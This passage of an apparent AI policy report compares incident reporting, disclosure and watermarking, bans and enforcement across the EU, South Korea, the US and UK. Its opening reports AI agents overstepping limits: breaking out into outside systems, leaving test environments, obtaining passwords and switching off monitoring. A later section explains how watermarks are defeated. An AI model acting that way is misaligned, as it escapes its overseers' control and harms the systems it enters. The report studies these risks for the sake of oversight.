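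The events before the Hugging Face attack are the best argument for going further. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. If the team that saw the unauthorised access in May had been obliged to report it, a senior manager would probably have had to consider what it meant. Officials could also have warned other developers, two of which, Anthropic and Meta, later disclosed similar cases. A report in June might still not have prevented the attack, since somebody would have had to read it and see its importance.

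Aviation has had a system for reporting near misses since the 1970s. American pilots report them to NASA, which removes the pilots' names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

The burden would be heavier in AI, because agents overstep their limits often. In AISI's July tests, they did so in ten of 122 runs. At that rate, a developer that ran 1,000 such tests a day would have to report about 80 events. The rate is probably much lower when the developers' filters are on, but the AI Office's safety team had only 38 people in July and could easily miss an important report among thousands of trivial ones.

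Confidentiality is the other difficulty. A useful report may describe an unrepaired software flaw, and a leak would help attackers. Companies also fear that officials will use their reports against them. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this does not rule out an investigation. If developers conclude that reporting incidents leads to fines, they may look less carefully for problems.

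Two levels of reporting would deal with much of this. Developers would report within days whenever a model entered an outside system without permission, even if it did no damage. For events that stayed inside the company, they would send regular totals and describe only new types in detail. The totals could use categories that Covino and colleagues suggest Congress ask about, such as leaving a test environment, obtaining passwords the model was not given, and switching off monitoring. Officials could store technical details separately and delay publication until the maker of the affected software had fixed the flaw.

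### What the reports would have to show

To compare these designs, researchers would need to know when each incident happened, when the company noticed it, when the company told officials, and when officials warned anyone else. A short deadline helps little if most of the delay comes before the company notices. From January, some incidents will fall under both California's and New York's laws, and it should become clear whether the earlier report to New York contains enough information to act on.

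Researchers should also check the reports against incidents that victims, journalists or outside experts uncover. If many of those are missing from the reports, either the definitions are too narrow or companies are ignoring them. Researchers should judge near-miss reporting by how often a serious incident follows similar, smaller events at the same company or a competitor. If that rarely happens, the extra reports are not worth the effort.

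California's emergency office must publish anonymised annual summaries of incidents from 2027. A summary with no incidents would be weak evidence that models were under control, because even the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have appeared in one.

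## What users must be told and how AI output must be marked

The EU's and South Korea's rules are more alike on disclosure than on any other duty. Both require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI, to mark generative AI output, and to label realistic fakes clearly. Their rules differ for businesses that only use AI to make their own content. Some US states have narrower disclosure laws, and the UK relies on older laws against misleading people.

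### Four duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It places two duties on system providers and two on deployers.

A system provider must design a chatbot so that people know from the first interaction that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases where there is "almost no doubt left" in an average user's mind. The exception can cover a coding tool sold only to professional developers, but not a customer helpdesk. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or burying a notice in the terms and conditions does not meet the requirement. One clear notice is usually enough, though chatbots that offer companionship or health advice will probably have to repeat it. An AI agent that makes bookings must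 also disclose whom it is acting for.

The provider must also mark AI-generated or altered text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and give people a way to check for the mark. Correcting spelling or removing red-eye from a photo does not trigger this duty, but summarising a text or replacing a face does. Providers of systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, nobody has to go back and label content made before August.

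Deployers must tell people when they use AI to infer emotions or to sort people into categories by their faces or voices. They must also disclose that deepfakes and some published text were made with AI.

The Act's definition of a deepfake is broader than the everyday one. It covers realistic images, audio and video of people, objects and places that somebody could wrongly take for authentic, whether or not the deployer intends to deceive. The European Commission counts a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff as a deepfake, but not a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower. Deployers must disclose deepfakes in a way people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough. Films, satire and other evidently creative works can use a less intrusive notice, such as one in the exhibition notes.

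Text needs a label only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public about a matter of public interest, such as health or politics. Even then, it needs no label if a competent person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility. DLA Piper's *Show your work* (2026) warns that a publisher loses this exception if AI rewrites the text after the editor has approved it. Most newspapers can probably avoid labels this way, so labels will appear mainly on text that nobody has checked, where readers most need a warning.

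### South Korea's Article 31

Under Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act, AI business operators, including developers and software firms, must tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI. They can do this in the contract, in the terms of use or on the screen, which allows notices in the small print that the EU would reject.

An operator that offers generative AI must also label the output as AI-made. The Enforcement Decree allows either a label that people can perceive or a mark that only software can read. An operator that chooses the software-readable mark must tell the user at least once, in text or by voice, that AI made the content. Under the ministry's guidelines, an on-screen notice can be enough for content that stays inside a service, but once users can download or share the content, the label or mark must go with it.

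The rule is stricter for sound, images and video that are hard to tell from reality. Users must be able to recognise clearly that AI made them, so an invisible mark alone is not enough. The operator must take its main users' age and physical condition into account. As in the EU, creative works may carry the notice where it does not spoil people's enjoyment.

Operators do not have to give notice when the use of AI is obvious, for example from the product's name, or when they use AI only for internal work.

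### Companies that only use AI

Under South Korea's Basic Act, a film studio that makes a trailer with another company's AI tool is a user and does not have to label the trailer. The company that supplies the tool must label the output, but the Act does not require the studio to keep that label, so the audience may see the trailer without one. In December 2025 the government said it would change other laws to make advertisers label AI-made advertisements, so companies cannot rely on the Basic Act alone to determine what they must label.

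In the EU, the same studio would be a deployer and would have to disclose any deepfakes in the trailer. The provider of the tool, not the studio, would have to add a machine-readable mark. According to the European Commission, if a company orders an advertisement from an agency and has no say in how the agency uses AI, the agency is the deployer, not the company.

Neither law requires private individuals to label AI output. EU law also exempts platforms that only pass on other people's content, though the Commission encourages them to preserve its AI marks.

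### American state laws and older British ones

No US federal statute requires companies in general to disclose that a chatbot is AI. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, and several states have more specific rules:

- California has since 2019 prohibited using a bot to sell something while intending to mislead people about its being a bot.
- Maine requires a clear notice if a business's chatbot could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human.
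- Utah requires businesses to disclose that a chatbot is AI when a customer clearly asks. Licensed professionals must volunteer this in some sensitive conversations.
- New York has since June 2026 required advertisers to disclose AI-generated performers who look like real people but depict nobody in particular.

California's AI Transparency Act is the closest American equivalent to the EU's marking duty. Legislators postponed its start to 2 August 2026, the day Article 50 began to apply. The Act covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Providers must put hidden marks in this content, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool.

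UK law imposes no general duty to disclose or mark AI content. Consumer law forbids businesses to mislead customers in ways that affect what they buy, which could include passing off a chatbot as a human adviser. Data-protection law requires a company to explain how it uses the personal data that customers type into a chatbot. The Advertising Standards Authority, the advertising industry's self-regulatory body, applies its ban on misleading advertisements whether or not AI made them. A business may therefore leave an AI image unlabelled if it is truthful, but adding a label to a misleading image does not necessarily make it acceptable.

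### One travel company in four places

Suppose a software firm sells a travel company an assistant that answers customers' questions, writes itineraries and makes pictures for the company's advertisements. One picture shows a real hotel with a much larger pool than it really has, and a smiling couple beside it who do not exist.

In the EU, the software firm must build in the notice to customers and mark both the itineraries and the picture. The travel company must visibly label the picture, because the Commission treats an image that makes a product look better than it is as a deepfake. The label would not make the advertisement lawful, since EU consumer law separately bans misleading advertisements. The itineraries need no visible label. According to DLA Piper, the duty to label public-interest text does not cover product advertisements or a chatbot's news summary that only the person who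 asked for it can see. An AI-written web page about a disease outbreak at the destination would probably need a visible label, unless a competent employee had reviewed it and somebody took editorial responsibility.

In South Korea, the software firm must give advance notice and clearly label the realistic picture when supplying it to the marketing staff, who already know that AI made it. The Basic Act does not give people who see the advertisement a right to a label. The travel company may also count as an operator, like the bank in the earlier example, but this is less clear.

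| Place | Notice that the chatbot is AI | Machine-readable mark | Visible label on the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Software firm must build it in | Required for the itineraries and the picture | Travel company must add one |
| South Korea | Software firm must give it, and possibly the travel company | Optional for ordinary output; not enough for the realistic picture | None required of the travel company under the Basic Act |
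| United States | Depends on the state | Required for the picture in California, if the system is large enough | Required in New York because of the couple, not the pool |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty | None required | No specific duty, but the picture may break the rules on misleading advertising |

### How the marks work

A language model gives each possible next token a score and picks among those with high scores. A watermarking method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published in 2023 uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" half at every step, then slightly raises the scores of the green tokens. Readers notice little, because several words would usually fit, but someone with the key can reconstruct the division and count the green tokens.

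Unmarked text should be about half green. For a text of T tokens, of which G are green, the detector calculates how far the count is from chance:

z = (G − T/2) ÷ (√T/2)

If 130 of 200 tokens are green, z is 30 ÷ 7.07, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high less than once in 50,000 times. In a text of 50 tokens, a similar share is 33 green tokens, which unmarked text would reach about once in 60 times. A detector that relied on such short texts would wrongly flag text by many human writers. The method also works badly where the model has little choice of words, as in a list of flight times.

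Google's SynthID uses a different procedure for choosing tokens but also depends on a statistical pattern. For images, it alters the pixels slightly in a way that a detector can recognise.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, the software records how it made an image, calculates a digital fingerprint of the image, and signs both with a private key. If someone alters the image or the record, the signature no longer matches. But anyone can delete the record, and a screenshot doesn't contain it. Text copied out of a chat window cannot carry metadata.

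### How well the marks survive

Metadata often disappears without anyone trying to remove it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded a video made with OpenAI's Sora, which carried C2PA metadata, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any sign that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. The test covered only one video, but it shows that viewers may not learn that a video is AI-generated even when the provider has marked it correctly.

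Text watermarks survive light editing better than rewriting. If a paraphrase destroys the pattern in half of the 200-token text above, the expected number of green tokens falls from 130 to 115, and z falls to about 2.1. Unmarked text scores that high about once in 50 times, so a detector set to keep false alarms rare would not flag the text. Han, Li and colleagues tested SynthID's text watermark in 2025 and found that paraphrasing the text, or translating it into another language and back, made the watermark much harder to detect, and a student can do either with a second chatbot.

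Image watermarks generally withstand cropping and compression, but not a determined attacker. In 2025 Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo presented UnMarker, a tool that removes watermarks without knowing how they work. Against the most resistant type they tested, it cut the best detection rate to 43%. The winners of a competition at the NeurIPS conference in late 2024 removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little visible damage to the images. These attackers were experts, but people with much less skill can use such a tool once someone publishes it.

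The opposite attack, making a genuine photograph register as AI-made, may be more harmful. Microsoft researchers warned in a 2026 report, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, that this is possible. A politician could use it to discredit a real picture.

A valid mark is therefore useful evidence that AI was involved, but a missing mark is almost no evidence that it wasn't. Marks work best for companies and people who have no reason to hide their use of AI, such as the travel company's marketing staff. They are much less effective against fraud, one of the dangers the European Commission cites as a reason for Article 50. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can often switch the watermark off.

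### What the EU's marking code asks for

The EU has a separate voluntary code for these duties, the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 June 2026. The code combines marking techniques because each has weaknesses. Providers that sign the code must normally put both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark in images, audio, video and documents such as PDFs. Plain text needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens needs no mark.

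Signatories must also:

- offer a detection tool, free for ordinary use, and delete what people upload to it immediately after the check
- test whether the marks survive screenshots, cropping, paraphrasing, translation and deliberate attacks
- forbid users to remove metadata marks intentionally, and not sell tools made for removing marks
- make their detection tools work together by 2 February 2027

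The last commitment addresses an inconvenience for fact-checkers, who currently have to upload an image to each AI company's tool in turn, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media.

By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the providers' section, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which refused to sign the code for general-purpose models. Amazon and xAI are not on the list. Lufthansa signed both the providers' and the deployers' sections. The legal consequences of signing or not signing are much the same as for the general-purpose code.

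Google signed the code with reservations. It warned that adding more rules while the technology is still developing "could contradict Europe's goals for competitiveness and simplification" (PPC Land, 2026). Google also fears that too many overlapping labels will make it harder for people to find the information they need. In user tests described in the code's annex, people noticed and understood labels better when the labels included explicit text, such as "AI generated". But the code requires only the letters "AI" and encourages deployers to add whether AI generated or modified the content.

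The code is weakest on text. Because text watermarks are unreliable, it lets signatories restrict the detector to verified experts, such as researchers and journalists. This protects people from being falsely accused of using AI, but an ordinary reader may have no way to check whether AI wrote a product review.

The code also sets no minimum detection rate. Signatories must show low error rates and make their marks as robust as technically feasible, but they can use their own tests until common benchmarks exist. National authorities can ask for the documentation, but the public has no right to see it. Two companies could both follow the code even if one's marks survived translation far more often than the other's. Outsiders could compare the marks if companies published detection rates after common kinds of editing, along with false alarm rates.

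## Banned uses and uses that carry extra duties

Labelling AI output does not make a harmful use acceptable, so the EU bans some uses of AI and attaches extra duties to others. South Korea's AI Basic Act contains duties but no bans, so prosecutors there rely on other statutes. British and American authorities mostly apply laws on sexual offences, online safety, discrimination and personal data, although lawmakers have begun to amend some of these laws to cover chatbots.

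### The EU bans most relevant to chatbots

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned eight practices since February 2025. Some of them, such as collecting faces from the internet to build a recognition database, have little to do with language models. A chatbot is more likely to break one of these four:

- manipulating or deceiving people so that they make decisions that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm
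- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty with the same result
- social scoring, which means rating people by their behaviour or character and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did
- inferring the emotions of workers or students from biometric data, such as their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons

The first two bans require significant harm, so they do not cover ordinary sales talk. This requirement also makes them hard to apply to companion chatbots, which people use as friends or romantic partners. If such a chatbot says it will be lonely when the user logs off, an authority would have to link that pressure to significant harm. The emotion ban covers a tool that detects anger in an employee's voice but not one that detects it in the employee's emails, because the European Commission does not treat written words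 as biometric data.

The EU has no special rules for companion chatbots beyond these bans and the duty to tell users they are talking to AI. In November 2026 the AI Act's advisory forum discussed companions as a possible subject for future work, according to Uuk.

### Sexual images and child abuse material

Bans on two more kinds of AI system began to apply on 2 December 2026: those that produce intimate images of real people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. The Commission had not proposed either ban. The Council added them to its negotiating position in March 2026 and Parliament adopted a similar ban, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. By then xAI's Grok had made huge numbers of sexualised pictures of real people, and regulators in Brussels, Dublin and London had opened investigations.

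A company that sells a general image generator must have reasonable safeguards against such output. The recitals of the EU's Omnibus give examples, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering what it produces and acting on reports of misuse. The safeguards must keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, but they don't have to be perfect. If users find a way round them, the company must respond.

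The ban on intimate images, popularly called the "nudification" ban, covers realistic images, video, audio and similar material that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity. It does not cover a picture that puts a classmate in a bikini without her consent if no intimate parts are visible, although users commonly asked Grok for such pictures. It probably does not cover a written sexual story about a real person either.

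It is also unclear when providers of open-weight models must have safeguards. The duty applies if people can produce the banned material "without requiring significant technical modification". Retraining a model for days is clearly a significant modification, but removing a filter may not be, since it can take only a few lines of code. The ban on child abuse material also creates a problem for testers, who may have to provoke a model into producing illegal images to find out whether its safeguards work. The Omnibus allows this only where national law does.

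The Commission's draft guidelines on the two bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, so companies must comply before they can read the final version. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, officials also used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day what they do to keep such apps from spreading. This could matter more than action against individual apps, because the maker of a banned app can release it again under another name but still needs a way to reach customers.

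In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar images for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They concluded that one in six women members were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That figure includes pages that only show a politician's portrait beside a link to a nudification tool, and search results whose content may have disappeared. Eight members, all women, had manipulated sexual images live online. Most of the harm was on small sites, often offshore, which a European authority will find hard to fine. The researchers point out that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing such images, while American and British law now requires removal within 48 hours.

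### British law on chatbots and illegal content

Eight in ten British children and two-thirds of adults use AI chatbots, and some of the children use them for companionship, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces as the communications regulator, requires the companies it covers to have systems that protect all users from illegal content and under-18s from harmful content (Woodhouse, *The Online Safety Act*, House of Commons Library, 2026).

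The Act was written mainly for search engines and services where users share content with one another. It covers a chatbot that searches the web or is part of a social network, but may not cover one that only answers a single user in private. According to Stephenson Harwood's *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, Ofcom could investigate X as a social network over the Grok pictures, but acknowledged that it didn't have enough power to act against the tool that made them.

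Parliament responded with the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April. The Act requires companies to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report and prevent people from uploading them again, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). It also criminalises nudification tools. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* notes that individuals can be criminally liable if a company fails to comply with an Ofcom order to act on intimate images. A law that took effect earlier in 2026 had already made it an offence to create such an image of another adult or ask someone to create one, according to JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*.

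For chatbots, the Act mostly gives ministers a power to extend the Online Safety Act to AI-generated illegal content through regulations. Tech Policy Press' *UK seeks more powers under Online Safety Act to tackle AI harms* reported that the government's proposal would let ministers amend any provision of the Online Safety Act for this purpose. They could therefore close the gap without a new Act of Parliament, but only for illegal content. A chatbot that encourages a 13-year-old to depend on it may be harmful without producing illegal content. As of 6 December 2026, ministers had not made the regulations, so private chatbots that the Online Safety Act did not already cover remained outside it.

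Legal commentators disagree about whether the Act also makes it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content. RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* reports that the Lords voted for this offence in March and that the government was expected to oppose it. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* lists such an offence among the Act's provisions. But the offence is probably not in the final Act, because AI minister Kanishka Narayan mentioned only the power to bring chatbots into scope when he described the Act to MPs in May, and MLex's summary of the final text also mentions only that power.

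### American rules on intimate images and companions

The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act deals with publishing, so a company does not break it if its tool makes an image that the user never posts. Federal law on child sexual abuse material is stricter and can also apply to possession.

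States have gone further on chatbots. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots but not chatbots used only for customer service, so the bank's assistant from the earlier example is exempt. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, such as referring them to a crisis line. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images, and it must remind the user every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required a similar suicide procedure since November 2025.

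These duties depend partly on what the operator knows about a user's age. A company that never asks users their age may owe a child fewer duties than a company that checks, but requiring everyone to prove their age would make adults hand over identity documents to use a chatbot.

Texas law comes closest to the EU's list of bans. Since January 2026, the state's Responsible AI Governance Act has prohibited developing or deploying AI with intent to encourage self-harm or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Intent is hard to prove against a company whose chatbot was meant to be helpful but gave a suicidal teenager dangerous advice.

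### South Korean law outside the Basic Act

Besides the criminal laws on sexual deepfakes described earlier, South Korea bans sexual material involving children, including realistic depictions of children who do not exist. The Telecommunications Business Act requires online services to remove illegal sexual images, including deepfakes, without delay once they learn of them. It also requires larger services to use technical filters.

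None of these laws requires safeguards in image generators. South Korea has no specific law on companion chatbots, but its data protection law requires companies to get a parent's consent before processing the personal data of a child under 14. This affects how a chatbot company signs up children, but not the chatbot's responses to them.

### High-risk and high-impact uses

The EU's list of high-risk uses includes hiring and managing workers, credit, life and health insurance, school admissions, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts. South Korea's high-impact list covers much of the same ground, including hiring and lending, and adds other uses such as nuclear facilities.

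In the EU, the software firm that builds a product for one of these uses has most of the duties, and the company that uses the product has several. South Korea places its duties on operators, usually the software firm.

| Duty | EU, high-risk systems | South Korea, high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Provider must find, test for and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Operator must draw up and carry out a plan |
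| Data and records | Provider must check training data for bias and build in automatic logs. Deployer must keep the logs for at least six months | Operator must keep documents on its safety measures |
| Human oversight | Provider must design for it. Deployer must assign competent people with the authority to intervene | Operator must have people manage and supervise the AI |
| Explanation | Deployer must explain the AI's role in a decision if a seriously affected person asks | Operator must be able to explain results, main criteria and training data, as far as technically possible |
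| Notice | Deployer must tell workers, their representatives and people subject to decisions | Operator must tell users in advance |
| User protection | Provider must give deployers instructions and correct faults | Operator must draw up and carry out protective measures |
| Assessment of effects on rights | Compulsory for some deployers | Operator need only make an effort |
| Status on 6 December 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 for the listed uses because standards were late | Binding since January 2026, with most investigations and fines on hold |

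The EU's softened duty on staff knowledge of AI, which already applies, also asks only for effort.

Both laws rely heavily on human oversight, which may not work well. In a 2025 experiment by Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington, 528 people chose job candidates with the help of simulated AI recommendations. When the recommendations were severely biased by race, participants followed them about 90% of the time. They were not professional recruiters with careers at stake, so the figure may overstate the problem. But a reviewer who sees a ranked list without seeing how the system treats different groups has little reason to overrule it. The EU Act asks overseers to stay aware of this tendency to trust machines, but a training course won't necessarily achieve that.

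### The assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require some deployers to write down, before using a high-risk system, how and how often they plan to use it, whom it may affect, what harm it could do, who will supervise it and what they will do if something goes wrong. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that score people's credit or price life and health insurance.

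The European Commission published a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment on 16 November 2026, with comments due by 15 January 2027. According to the Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, deployers will have to use the final version, send the results to the authorities and update them when circumstances change. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of the data protection assessment that many already write under EU privacy law.

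The assessment makes deployers think about people who never see the system. A welfare office might notice that applicants without a fixed address will get worse scores because the system treats a missing postcode as a warning sign. But deployers judge their own plans. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the duty's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. Most private employers do not have to carry out the assessment, although hiring is on the high-risk list.

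### A recruiter ranks 1,000 applicants

Suppose a private recruitment agency uses a language-model tool to score 1,000 CVs for a warehouse manager's job. Staff interview only the people the tool shortlists. The tool shortlists 120 of the 600 men (20%) and 56 of the 400 women (14%).

The usual first check is the *impact ratio*, which divides the lower selection rate by the higher one:

0.14 ÷ 0.20 = 0.70

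A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under an old American rule of thumb. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large only about 1.5% of the time. The men may still have had more relevant experience, so the ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof of discrimination. With 100 applicants and similar percentages, chance could easily explain the gap. A small agency may therefore be unable to detect a bias that the software firm could find by combining results from many customers.

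**European Union.** The tool is on the high-risk list, but the duties do not apply until 2 December 2027. The Act exempts some systems in listed fields, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task, and the EU's rights agency, FRA (2025), has warned that this exemption could become a loophole. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might be exempt, but the ranking tool cannot be, because it profiles people. From December 2027, the software firm would have to test the tool for bias and document how it works. The agency using it would have to assign a competent person to oversee it, keep the logs and tell applicants about it. The agency would not need to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, though a city council using the same tool would.

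Even then, the tool could be exempt as a system already on the market. If one copy was lawfully sold before the deadline, later copies of the same unchanged design are exempt too, so a recruiter that buys the tool in 2029 could get a system that never had to comply.

Other EU law protects the applicants too. Sex discrimination in hiring is illegal whether or not the employer intended it. Data protection law restricts important decisions made solely by machine. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, and the same reasoning could apply to a shortlist. If the employer also used the tool to infer candidates' emotions from their voices in video interviews, that would probably break the ban on emotion recognition at work, which the Commission reads as covering recruitment.

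The agency needs to know applicants' ethnicity to find out whether the tool disadvantages an ethnic group, but EU privacy law treats that data as especially sensitive. The Omnibus now lets providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias if nothing else would work. They must protect the data, delete it afterwards and not share it with other parties. Read literally, the ban on sharing would prevent the agency from sending the records to the software firm, which is better able to fix the fault. The permission also does not require anyone to look for bias.

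**United Kingdom.** The UK has no AI-specific duty, but the Equality Act 2010 applies in full. A ranking method that puts women at a disadvantage is unlawful unless the recruiter can show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. When a machine alone makes a significant decision about applicants, data protection law also lets them learn about the decision, challenge it and have a person review it. Since February 2026 companies have had more freedom to make such decisions, provided they offer these safeguards. The safeguards do not apply if a person is meaningfully involved, so the agency's duty to offer them may depend on whether its staff read any of the 824 rejected CVs.

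British regulators have shown that older laws can also apply to companies that supply the software. In 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office audited several providers of AI recruitment tools and made almost 300 recommendations. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics and that others guessed gender and ethnicity from names.

**United States.** Federal law forbids hiring methods that disproportionately exclude a group unless the job requires them. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give such cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. A federal judge in California has allowed one such suit to proceed against Workday, which sells hiring software, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, Workday could be liable without any AI statute. In May 2025 the judge let other applicants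 over 40 join the case.

State and local rules add more specific duties:

| Place | What it requires for the ranking tool | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly independent bias audit with published impact ratios, and notice to candidates | Applies since 2023 |
| California | Compliance with discrimination law when using automated tools, and four years of records | Applies since October 2025 |
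| Illinois | No discriminatory effect from AI in hiring, and notice to applicants | Applies since January 2026 |
| Texas | No AI deployed with intent to discriminate; unequal results alone do not prove intent | Applies since January 2026 |
| Colorado | Notice, an explanation after a rejection, correction of wrong data and human review | Starts 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's original 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators first postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with the narrower law in the table, after xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the original in court. Under the new law, a rejected applicant learns more about the decision, but the recruiter no longer has to look for discrimination beforehand. The 0.70 ratio would appear in New York City's audit, but the city sets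 no minimum ratio.

**South Korea.** Hiring is on the high-impact list, and the duties have applied to companies since January. But the software firm may be exempt under the ministry's narrow reading because the agency's staff make the final choice. The agency may count only as a user, with no duties under the Basic Act. Data protection law also lets South Koreans refuse a decision or demand an explanation of it, but only if the decision was fully automated. A recruiter who approves the tool's shortlist without reading it could therefore weaken both protections, unless a court looked at what the recruiter actually did. Ordinary discrimination law would still apply.

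### Should duties follow the use or the model?

UK ministers prefer to regulate AI where people use it. Narayan told MPs in May 2026 that the government was ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. The recruitment case supports this approach, because the model's developer cannot know that one of its thousands of business customers has a warehouse job to fill, which skills the job needs or whom the agency rejected. The developer could not meet a duty to make the model fair for every possible use, and two employers can reasonably want different things from the same ranking.

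Labour MP Anneliese Dodds challenged Narayan, saying that the AI Security Institute's tests had not stopped Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether the voluntary approach needed review. Narayan replied that a number of those instances were illegal. That is true, but to enforce the law the police would have to pursue many thousands of users, whereas xAI could block such requests for everyone at once.

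The provider of an AI tool can recognise the harm in a request to undress a woman in a photograph from a single exchange, and can refuse it. It therefore makes sense that the EU's new ban makes the provider responsible for safeguards against this use as well as prohibiting it. By contrast, a recruiter or software firm can detect bias in a shortlist only by comparing many applicants.

General assistants make the use-based approach harder to apply, because a recruiter can rank CVs by pasting them into an ordinary chatbot. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider cannot escape the high-risk duties by excluding high-risk uses in a blanket clause in its terms of service if its manuals, examples or advertising make those uses foreseeable. It must exclude them "clearly, concretely and coherently" in all its materials, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. The guidelines also treat an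 AI agent as a whole, so a company cannot avoid the duties by dividing a hiring agent into harmless steps, such as reading CVs and sending emails.

This stops a provider from advertising its chatbot to recruiters while forbidding recruitment in the small print. But if the provider properly excludes hiring and a recruiter uses the chatbot for it anyway, she may become the provider of a high-risk system because she has given the chatbot a new purpose. She would then have to produce technical documentation and run bias tests for a product she did not build. The original provider would normally have to help her with information and technical access, but under the Omnibus it does not have to if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. She is unlikely to comply, and officials are unlikely to find out, because her shortlist looks the same as one she made by hand.

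It would be better to divide the duties so that the provider of a widely used assistant had to test it on a few common high-stakes tasks, such as ranking CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and publish the results even if its terms forbid those tasks. The recruiter would still be responsible for checking her own shortlists. Providers could reasonably object that results from artificial CVs may not apply to a particular employer's applicants, and that publishing them might look like approval of the use. But the recruiter could still learn from the results about bias that she could not detect in 100 applications.

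## Penalties, powers and enforcement so far

The EU can impose large fines on model developers and take their models off the market. South Korea's fines are small, and most are on hold. In the US, the states and the Federal Trade Commission do most of the enforcement. Britain's AISI cannot punish anyone, but other regulators there can fine companies up to a tenth of their worldwide revenue.

### What the AI Office can do to a model developer

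Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents from a developer and, if those are not enough, examine the model itself. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to correct the problem or, in an extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer promises to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the promise legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to how companies settle EU competition cases.

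The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same maximum for a developer that withholds information, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, which Article 101 does not contain. A lower maximum for these offences would reward a developer for hiding a serious breach.

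Before the European Commission fines a developer, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It also lets the developer's outside lawyers and experts see most of the evidence, if they keep it confidential. When the Commission sets the fine, it must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and what the developer had promised under a code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

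The €15 million alternative is hardest on small developers. It equals 3% of turnover for a company with €500 million in annual turnover, but 30% for one with €50 million. Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement* explains that, for companies that build or use AI systems, the Act limits small firms' fines to the lower of the two amounts. Article 101 has no such rule for model developers, so small ones have to rely on the general requirement that fines be proportionate.

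### Chatbots under the AI Office

The AI Omnibus put the AI Office in charge of products such as ChatGPT, as well as AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National authorities remain responsible for some of these systems, including those used in critical infrastructure and the courts.

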